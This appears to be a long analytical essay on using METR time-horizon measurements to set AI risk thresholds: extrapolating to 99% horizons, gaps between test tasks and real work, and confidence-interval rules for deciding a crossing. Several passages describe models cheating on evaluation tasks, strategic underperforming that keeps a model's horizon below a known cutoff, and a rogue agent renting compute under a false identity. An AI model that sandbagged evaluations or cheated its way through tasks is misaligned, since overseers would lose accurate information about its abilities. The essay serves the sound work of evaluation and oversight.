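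All of these curves also assume that success approaches 100% on short enough tasks, but real agents occasionally fail trivial ones. METR tested a curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, based loosely on research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. Adding that ceiling to the logistic curve with a ratio of 5 cuts the 99% horizon from 12 minutes to 5 and eliminates the 99.9% horizon, because success never reaches 99.9% at any task length. Similarly, an agent that slips on 1 in 80 tasks regardless of their length has no 99% horizon.

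### Risk within a task

Hamilton and Ord inferred from the shape of the curve that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. This would matter for rogue replication, because an agent that had kept an operation going for a week would be more likely to last the second week than it had been to last the first. But a horizon curve compares different tasks, which differ in difficulty as well as length.

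Suppose half of all projects are easy for an agent and half are hard. It completes 90% of the easy week-long projects and 10% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. Suppose also that the risk of failure is constant within each project. The success rates for two-week projects are then 0.9², or 81%, and 0.1², or 1%, for an average of 41%. Half of all attempts therefore fail in the first week, but only 18% of the survivors fail in the second. Because most of the hard projects fail in the first week, the averages make the risk seem to fall sharply even though it is constant within each project.

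Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the logistic curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Every model in the table of measured ratios meets this condition, so more data on the curve alone would not show which of the three is happening.

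Repeated attempts at the same task do help. In the example, the agent attempts each one-week project twice. Both attempts succeed in 81% of the easy projects and 1% of the hard ones, which again averages 41%. This matches the success rate for a single attempt at a two-week project, because under a constant risk two separate weeks are as risky as two weeks in a row. If the risk fell during a project, the second week in a row would be safer than a fresh first week, so the matching project would be longer than two weeks. If the risk rose, it would be shorter. In Zhao's model, the matching length is 2^(1/*k*) times the original one, so *k* can be calculated from the two lengths.

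Zhao applied this to METR's public records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. In the original suite, the evidence pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models. Those results came from comparing attempts started at different times, so that a shared technical fault would not make two attempts look alike. The newer suite gave less consistent results. Nine of ten leading models showed a rising risk when Zhao used every pair of attempts, but none did when Zhao included only tasks that people had timed.

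Even the stronger result could mean either that agents' mistakes build up as they work or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI. Zhao writes that telling these apart requires tests of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data do not include. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. So the evidence no longer supports the claim that agents grow more reliable as they work, but it does not yet establish the opposite.

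None of this changes the conversion table, which needs only the average success rate at each length, but it matters if a threat model requires several successes at one kind of job. In an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding at the same task four times out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If attempts were independent, an even chance of four successes would require an 84% success rate on each attempt, and the logistic curve with a ratio of 5 would make the horizon about seven times shorter. Agents tend to repeat their successes as well as their failures, so converting to a higher rate would make such an operation look further off than it is.

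### A flat stretch in the curve

All the rules so far assume that multiplying human time by a given factor adds the same amount of difficulty at any task length. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026 and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. They used the same spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, for every AI system. A second version also allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

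To compare the methods, they fitted each one to about four fifths of the task groups and used it to predict the results on the rest. Both versions did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures, including those for 80% horizons. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall inside the flat stretch. For the strongest systems, the new curves were nearly the same as the old ones.

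That is reassuring about the 50% horizons of recent models, but less so about their 99% horizons. The 12 minutes from the logistic rule falls in the middle of the flat stretch. If an agent's success rate is almost the same for all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, its 99% horizon is more than 30 minutes when that rate is 99.2%, but less than 2 minutes when it is 98.8%. Two curves that differ by 0.4 percentage points could look identical on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%.

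The curve is also uncertain for long tasks. The current suite stops at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. Difficulty might level off again or rise more steeply. A conversion from a 40-hour horizon already relies on tasks beyond the suite's range.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

Evaluators could avoid these assumptions by measuring the 99% horizon directly. The METR author estimates that this would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, which is consistent with a simple calculation. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 300 tasks is therefore just enough to conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 99%. If the agent fails once, evaluators need more than 470 tasks to reach the same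 conclusion. For 99.9%, they need about 3,000 tasks even with a perfect score.

The suite METR (2026) released in January is far too small for this. An agent that completed all 31 of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more could still have a true success rate as low as 91% on work of that length.

Six attempts at each of 50 tasks provide much less information than one attempt at each of 300, because repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were unanimous, with every attempt succeeding or every attempt failing. The logistic curve would have predicted about 60% if attempts had been independent. The tasks also have to be very different, because a suite with many similar ones could miss the kind of problem that makes the agent fail.

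That kind of problem can dominate the result. If an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on nine tasks out of ten and half the time on the tenth, its average is about 95%. It would easily pass a 99% cutoff when tested on typical tasks but fall well short on tasks picked at random. Even at an 80% success rate, the choice between a typical task and a random one can change the horizon by about a factor of ten, according to Zhao's summary of earlier work. METR's horizons are closer to those for random tasks, which are also the ones that matter to someone who can't choose which problems an agent will face.

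Faulty tasks are another obstacle, because a 99% success rate allows only three failures in 300 tasks, and three broken tasks would account for all of them. METR's January revision removed or changed 68 of the original 170 tasks. Those tasks were not necessarily all faulty, but the scale of the revision suggests that a good enough suite would need a lot of checking.

The human work needed to time the tasks depends on the task length in the cutoff. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. At that rate, timing 300 tasks of 12 minutes would take about 240 hours, which is feasible, though METR notes that very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. Timing 300 tasks of eight hours would take 9,600 hours, nearly four times the human work behind the whole 2025 paper. For 300 month-long tasks, even one attempt at each would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of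 one person's work.

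## Correcting for the gap between test tasks and real operations

Even a 99% horizon measured on thousands of tasks would describe only tasks like those in the suite. A cutoff concerns work outside the suite, such as breaking into a company's network or running a research project, where agents may do better or worse. Anyone comparing a published horizon with a cutoff first has to decide how much to shorten or lengthen the horizon. The available evidence suggests corrections ranging from almost nothing to a factor of a hundred. Much of that range reflects differences between kinds of work, but some may reflect whose working hours the evaluators counted.

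### Other fields

In July 2025, METR published a study that applied its method outside software. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, according to METR's piece on the limits of time horizons. In visual computer use, where an agent operates programs by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Horizons for physical work are also far shorter than those for software. In the same piece, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

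Dividing GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours by 40 to 100 would give a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for visual computer use. But that factor comes from mid-2025 models, and it stays the same only if both fields improve at the same pace. METR found similar exponential trends across fields, but even similar trends can change the factor. If the horizon doubles every three months in one field and every four months in another, the ratio between them changes by a factor of two each year.

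An AI's weakness in one field matters only if the dangerous operation requires that field. An AI intruder can do most of its work from a command line. A rogue agent trying to rent computers under a false identity may have to get through web forms and image CAPTCHAs, where its software horizon is little help. But it could pay a person to do that part, and then the weakness would hardly slow it down.

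Some sets of tasks don't have a time horizon. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours of work involved, so success should fall as price rises. The METR author still doesn't know why it doesn't. Even in software, METR's own field, we can't assume that success will fall with task length as it usually does.

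Computer intrusion bears more directly on danger than general programming does, and there is little reason to think that a software horizon greatly overstates what agents can do in it. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. Such results are better evidence about intrusion than a software horizon divided by some factor, because they come from the kind of operation the cutoff concerns. AISI's cybersecurity horizons should be compared with METR's 80% horizons, not with its headline figures. The main thing missing from the simulations is an active defender, which justifies some correction, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

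### What the test tasks leave out

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. Software scores every task automatically. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. The environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

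A rogue agent would face the opposite of test conditions in nearly every respect. It would have limited money, and a cloud provider's fraud team would be looking for it. One careless payment could get its account closed permanently, and the provider may change its identity checks partway through. These differences are less worrying for research inside an AI company, where most mistakes can be undone.

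The researchers turned such differences into 16 "messiness factors", scored every task that takes a person at least a minute for messiness, and compared agents' results on the messier half with those on the tidier half. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this should have been the paper's main result because the messier tasks are more realistic.

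The 30% figure is hard to use as a correction because it describes models up to early 2025, the best of which had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and averages over tasks of many lengths. If the messier tasks were also longer, their length would explain some of the failures. A correction should use the drop in success from tidy to messy tasks of the same length. If the 50% horizon on the logistic curve is five times the 80% horizon, a drop from 50% to 30% would make the horizon 2.7 times shorter, and a drop to 10% would make it 13 times shorter.

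METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A project's owners might reject a code fix that passes every automatic test, for instance because it lacks documentation. Training probably widens this gap. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for answers that pass a check, so any task that a program can score can also be used for training. To build a scorable test that didn't overstate real performance at all, METR would need training tasks more realistic than the AI companies' own, which the METR author calls hard. There may also be a selection effect, because METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two.

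Witkin adds that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of the longer tasks in the 2025 suite, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks Witkin could trace into the suite, 11 had public solutions, and the tasks themselves were public in another 10.

Witkin also objects to the human times. METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so most testers had a reason to take their time. From recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that testers spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "12-minute" task might therefore contain only three minutes of real work. This matters much less for long tasks, so it affects a 99% horizon more than a 50% one. METR also leaves out failed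 human attempts, which biases the human times downward.

Witkin's evidence supports correcting the level of horizons and doubting the slope more than METR does, but it doesn't justify discarding the measurements, so Witkin's conclusion that the graph cannot be saved is too strong. A reader replied under the article that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics would help more by predicting where its results will and won't carry over. Some commentators predicted in 2025 that the trend would not extend beyond software, and METR's study of other fields suggests that they were probably wrong.

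### Work that needs judgement

For its November 2026 update, METR tested models on parts of AI research that a program can't score. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. If both findings are right, the bar must be lower than being useful to METR's staff.

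In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a dataset of this kind in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. It comes from Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how it works. The dataset has 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human reference rater has given each critique seven scores between 0 and 1, covering its overall quality, how central its target is to the position, its strength, correctness and clarity, how much dead weight it carries, and whether it keeps to a single issue. The model reads the position, the critique and a rating guide, then gives its own seven scores. The penalty for disagreeing with the reference rater is

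0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. If the reference rater finds a critique unclear, with a clarity score below 0.5, only overall quality and clarity count, half each. A model that is 0.3 off on overall quality and right about everything else gets a penalty of 0.15.

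A person can presumably read and score one critique in minutes. Models that can finish week-long software projects about half the time therefore do worse than people on a task hundreds of times shorter, and no fixed correction factor would convert the software result into this one. But philosophers disagree about which objections are good, so a low score could partly reflect a difference in taste between the model and the reference rater.

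These results matter most for automated research, where someone has to choose which questions to pursue and notice when an experiment means less than it seems to. OpenAI's researchers had similar complaints about their agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the company sampled, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This weakness may therefore not last long. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish, so the doubling time for software tasks can't be used to set a cutoff that depends on judgement.

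### How agents do at OpenAI

The most direct evidence about real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. In October, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

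Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If both kinds of task were equally long, these rates would imply a seventeenfold difference in horizon on the logistic curve used above. A single correction for "AI research" would hide most of this variation.

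The two success rates for October give a rough horizon. If the tasks are placed at the geometric middle of each range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logistic curve through the two points has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon in METR's tests is 40 hours, which is 18 times as long. Its 80% horizon would be about 8 hours at the usual ratio of 5 between the two horizons, which is 29 times as long. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's agents in October were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The 80% estimate for October is also much less reliable than the 50% estimate, because 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks used to calculate it.

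OpenAI warns that its mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The measure also counts a task as a failure if a person steps in, even just to answer a question. In an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, as The Rundown AI noted. If that share still held in October, agents with some human help would have completed more than 70% of such tasks. The rate without help is the relevant one for a rogue agent, which has nobody to ask, but the rate with help is more relevant for a developer automating its research, who can usually spare someone for a few minutes.

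The September report also announced that OpenAI now had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail at more than half of three-hour tasks, because doing some long tasks is much easier than doing half of them.

### Naam's critique and the replies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used these figures to argue that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are wrong. METR hasn't measured every recent model, so forecasters estimate the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Naam compared 80% horizons estimated this way with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal AI use. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal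 horizon and 41 times Google's. The original "AI 2027" scenario's forecast was more than 110 times each company's internal horizon.

Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's is close to the 16 minutes calculated above, so Naam's reading of its data looks reasonable. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

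One reply is that the ECI is a poor way to estimate a time horizon. This weakens the factor of 133 more than the factor of 33. The factor of 133 uses an estimate of 26.7 hours, over three times the 8 hours that METR's reported figure for GPT-6 Astra suggests. With 8 hours, the gap to OpenAI's 12 minutes would be a factor of 40. If the factor of 33 is based on the same 12 minutes, the estimate for OpenAI's own model was about 6.6 hours, a little below what METR's figure suggests, so the gap for that model would be slightly larger without the ECI.

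Others suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this because of the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic. But a lead at Anthropic would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much better in tests than in real operations at OpenAI. It would mean only that OpenAI's internal figures understate what the most capable agents can do, which is still a good reason not to base a general warning line on one company's data.

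The strongest objection is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to make an improvement that the method can't deliver, whereas METR checks that its tasks can be done. If the same share *u* of tasks is impossible at every length, the agents' success rate on the possible ones is the reported rate divided by (1 − *u*). The table repeats the horizon calculation for several values of *u*.

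| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon in March | 50% horizon in October | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 16 min | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 1 h | 3 h | 26 min | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 1 h 12 min | 4 h 8 min | 44 min | 3.9 months |
| 30% | 1 h 29 min | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 18 min | 3.6 months |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the gap at 80% success would shrink from a factor of 29 to 11, and if 30% were impossible, to about 6. Impossible tasks also make progress look slower than it is, because the reported success rate can't rise above the share of tasks that are possible. If 30% were impossible, the doubling time would match the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest suite. None of this shows that the share is anywhere near that high, and even at 30% a sizeable gap would remain.

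The rest could come from how each organisation counts hours. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need. OpenAI bases its figures on estimates of human effort, and if it has its own researchers in mind, they would get much more done in an hour than METR's newcomer. If the difference is the same 5 to 18 times as between contractors and maintainers of METR's code, an internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. The upper end is the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, so the two sets of figures might hardly conflict.

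Naam's practical point holds whatever the cause of the gap. Someone who reads "40 hours" as a week of a researcher's work will greatly overestimate what an agent can do in a laboratory. For a cutoff about automated research, it makes sense to divide METR's 50% horizon by something like 5 to 20 before comparing it with employees' hours, or better, to base the cutoff on a developer's internal success rates. This division would be a mistake for a cutoff about network intrusion. An attacker is usually new to the network, so METR's newcomer hours are already the right unit. The results on AISI's networks also give no sign that agents do many times worse at intrusion than at programming.

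### When a test understates ability

All the corrections so far shorten the horizon, but a test can also make an agent look weaker than it is. If the scaffold cuts off long outputs or handles errors badly, the agent will fail tasks that the model could do. METR therefore tries scaffolds on separate practice tasks and fixes such faults before the real test. On the logistic curve with a ratio of 5, better tools that raise success from 50% to 65% at a given length double the horizon.

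A model's results can also depend on its budget. METR limits the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run, and its evaluators check afterwards whether the limit was high enough. People with more at stake may spend far more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded group could do with a model should test it with a budget of roughly that size, or at least check whether results are still improving when the budget runs out.

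More troublingly, a model may do badly on purpose, for instance because good results would lead its developer to restrict it. Neither a longer test nor the confidence interval would reveal this, because both treat failures as inability. Suppose a model with a true 50% horizon of 40 hours deliberately fails one task in ten, whatever the length. Its measured 50% horizon falls only to 31 hours, but its 80% horizon falls from 8 hours to 3 hours 35 minutes. A model that deliberately failed only the longest tasks could keep its horizon below any cutoff it knew about.

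METR looked for strategic underperformance in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI systems reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating, which inflates the measured horizon unless evaluators catch it. METR had more confidence in the result because OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The check works only while a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions, so a low horizon is weak evidence that a model is below the line if evaluators can't read or trust its reasoning.

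## Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Suppose a developer has promised to act once a model reaches a 50% horizon of 20 hours on METR's 1.1 suite. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Whether the model has reached the 20-hour threshold depends on which of these numbers the developer uses, so the promise is incomplete unless the developer specifies one.

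### Three ways to read one interval

Mythos Preview has not crossed the line if the whole interval must lie above it, because the lower bound is only 8.5 hours. The model has crossed if the interval only needs to reach the line, because the upper bound is 55 hours. The point estimate doesn't settle this, because "at least 16 hours" could mean 17 or 30.

To see how often each rule would go wrong, we can assume that measurement errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale and as large as they were for Mythos Preview, whose interval spans a factor of 6.5, or about 2.5 in each direction from the middle. The last three columns give the chance that each rule reports that a model has crossed a 20-hour line.

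| Rule for reporting a crossing | Estimate needed | True horizon 10 h | True horizon 20 h | True horizon 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound above the line | 51 h | almost never | 2.5% | 31% |
| Point estimate above the line | 20 h | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| Upper bound above the line | 8 h | 69% | 97.5% | almost always |

The lower-bound rule risks missing dangerous models, and would miss even one at twice the line about two times in three. The upper-bound rule risks false alarms, and would wrongly flag most models at half the line. The point estimate is equally likely to err in either direction, and would flag a model exactly at the line about half the time.

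Which error to prefer depends on what each would cost. If *p* is the chance that the model is really above the line, acting is worthwhile when

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

For Mythos Preview, *p* is about 36% if the true horizon is as likely to be above 16 hours as below, and 56% if the middle of the interval, 22 hours, is the better guess. These figures are rough guides, because a confidence interval doesn't strictly give such a probability. Even at 36%, acting makes sense if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer could easily accept acting on those odds if the response were another month of testing, but would want a better estimate before agreeing to stop training.

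The rules also give developers different incentives to pay for good tests. Under the upper-bound rule, a better test can bring a model back under the line by narrowing the interval. In 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper bound was 25 minutes over a 20-hour line. On the January 2026 suite, which has more long tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the upper bound fell to 12 hours 9 minutes, well below the line. Under the lower-bound rule, a developer benefits from a poor test, because a wide interval keeps the lower bound down.

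None of the rules can make fine distinctions. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since an unusually easy task suite raises the estimates for all of them, but the author sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

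### Why the 1.1 suite gives out at 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. Suppose all 31 took 15.5 hours, the geometric mean of 8 and 30, and success followed the logistic curve with a ratio of 5 between the 50% and 80% horizons. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then solve about 16 of the 31 tasks, and a model with a 55-hour horizon about 23. A model with a 20-hour horizon would solve about 17, so one or two tasks would decide whether a model had crossed the line.

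A model's measured horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks in the suite. In March, METR recalculated each model's horizon without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four research engineering tasks from RE-Bench caused almost all of that drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at them, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the high success rates reflect a real strength, because these tasks require the agent to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at that.

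Random errors in the human times add to the problem. METR found that 80% of individual attempts by its testers fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors make the longest listed times more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the measured horizons of models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. The table shows the effect on Opus 4.6.

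| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's official method | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected for random errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The correction for random errors is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out that it should be zero. The lowest figure is almost exactly at the bottom of the official interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the interval covers these choices. A developer who looked only at the point estimate could defend any of the four numbers.

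METR's November suite removes part of this difficulty because its longer tasks extend well beyond 20 hours. Evaluators can therefore judge a 20-hour line from tasks on both sides of it instead of extrapolating. Precision still depends on how many tasks lie near the line. With 31 different tasks of exactly the right length, and one attempt at each, the margin of error would be a factor of about 2.3 in each direction on the same logistic curve. Telling a 16-hour horizon from a 20-hour one would take about 420 tasks, and having a person complete each of them once would take 8,400 hours.

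Most human times in the new suite are estimates. Independent errors largely cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low does not. The METR author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such a bias in the estimates for long tasks could also have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

A line set on the old suite doesn't transfer automatically to the new one, as GPT-5's 55% jump in January showed. The developer would have to run several models on both suites and adjust the line by the typical difference. Faisal relays a figure of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, without error bars. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two each way, so the range would be 20 to 80 hours, and even the lower bound would reach the line.

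### Cheating runs and broken tasks

Before fitting any curve, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR calculated the horizon under several answers:

| Runs in which the model cheated | Seven faulty tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Kept | 2 h 42 min |
| Count as failures | Dropped | 3 h 28 min |
| Count as successes | Kept | about 3 h 50 min |
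| Count as successes | Dropped | about 5 h 15 min |

Together, the two changes nearly double the horizon, though they affect very few runs. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. METR marked those 14 as failures, which lowered the estimate by more than an hour and the upper bound from 10 hours to 6. With both lenient choices, the interval ran from 2 hours to 17.4 hours, close to a 20-hour line.

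METR's practice of counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, because an agent that cheated has not shown that it can do the work. The strict figure could be somewhat low, though, since the agent might have succeeded honestly had the exploit been closed. The better remedy is to close the exploit and run the task again.

The faulty tasks were ambiguous or needed tools that the agent lacked. METR found them by inspecting only failed runs, so it would have missed any broken task that let agents pass too easily. Dropping the tasks it found can therefore only raise the measured horizon. Doing so also raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the choice matters when an evaluator compares a model's horizon with a fixed number of hours, but hardly at all when comparing it with its predecessor's.

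The scaffold can matter more than either choice. METR estimated a horizon of under an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, although the set of tasks differed slightly. Tests against a warning line should use the best scaffold available, since a determined user would choose it.

Scoring choices matter little for a model far below the line, but GPT-5.6 Sol was not far below it. METR's task-length estimates for the model in June ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Whoever sets the line should therefore fix the scoring rules before the test, so that a developer that dislikes the result can't look for a rule that reverses it.

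### Errors that all models share

METR's confidence intervals don't account for errors in the human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the 1.1 suite have no valid human time and use an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler found in the November re-analysis that a systematic error in the human times could put every horizon off by a factor of 2.3.

If METR's horizons are 2.3 times too long, Mythos Preview's interval becomes 3.7 to 24 hours. If they are too short by the same factor, it becomes 19.6 to 127 hours. In both cases, the model still crosses the line under the upper-bound rule and still doesn't under the lower-bound rule, though in the second case the lower bound is only just below the line. The point estimate of 16 hours becomes either 7 or 37, which are on opposite sides of the line.

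Even a harmless choice, such as how to average the testers' times, can change whether a model crosses the line. METR uses the geometric mean, and the METR author says the ordinary average would be about 25% higher. Lengthening every task by 25% would turn a 16-hour horizon into a 20-hour one.

Testing the model again or testing more models doesn't reduce this kind of error. But the error shifts every model's horizon by about the same factor, which is why doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the re-analysis. A developer can therefore state the line relative to a known model, for example "twice the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with the same scoring", so that errors in the human completion times cancel out. The developer still needs some idea of what the reference model can do in practice, but that is easier to find out than the true length of a 20-hour task,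 because people have already used the model.

For lines set at 80% success, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* claims a much larger shared error. It argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length rather than one picked at random. This probably overstates the error, since METR fits its curves to results on all the tasks, including the hard ones.

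### Ruling out a crossing in advance

A measurement describes one model on the day of the test, and the developer may already have a better one. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore asked how high OpenAI's horizons could plausibly be by April 2026. It worked in three steps:

1. METR resampled its data many times, drawing groups of tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Each resample gave both a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years.
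2. In each resample, METR projected that horizon forward at that growth rate. It started the clock 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a level that only one resample in 40 exceeded.

The result for April was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The projection covers about 220 days to the end of April, including the 60-day allowance. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 9.5 hours in that time. The other four hours come from resamples in which the model starts with a longer horizon, growth is faster, or both. At that doubling time, the allowance alone adds about 40%.

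METR then widened the bound to 20 hours to allow for other projection methods. It had chosen the 60 days before hearing anything from OpenAI. METR wrote that confidential information it received later supported the 20-hour figure, but outsiders can't check this.

Later measurements of OpenAI's models mostly stayed within the bound. On 20 March, the longest horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so every OpenAI model on the list was below that. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours 18 minutes by the lowest of METR's counts, but the next count, 71 hours, was far above the bound. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in November was 40 hours, double the bound, but METR had projected only six months ahead.

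Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in March, and possibly more than 20, compared with the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for OpenAI. The two numbers come from different task suites, and if the newer suite lengthened all horizons as much as it lengthened GPT-5's, the projection would become nearly 21 hours. Mythos Preview's result doesn't refute a projection about OpenAI, but a government that had used that projection as a ceiling for the whole industry would have been relying on the wrong company's trend. A bound for the industry has to start from the leading developer, and outsiders may not know which one that is. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

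Resampling old data also can't produce growth much faster than any in the data, but AI that speeds up AI research could. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace of improvement from rising beyond the doubling it had already estimated, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). If OpenAI's doubling time had halved from four months to two in November 2025, the task length would have grown from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 34 hours over the same 220 days, well beyond the widened bound.

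### How far below the line to act

A developer that wants to act before a crossing needs a trigger below the line. The distance depends on how far the estimate may be too low and on how much models can improve before anyone looks again:

trigger = line / ( *u* × 2^(*d*/*D*) )

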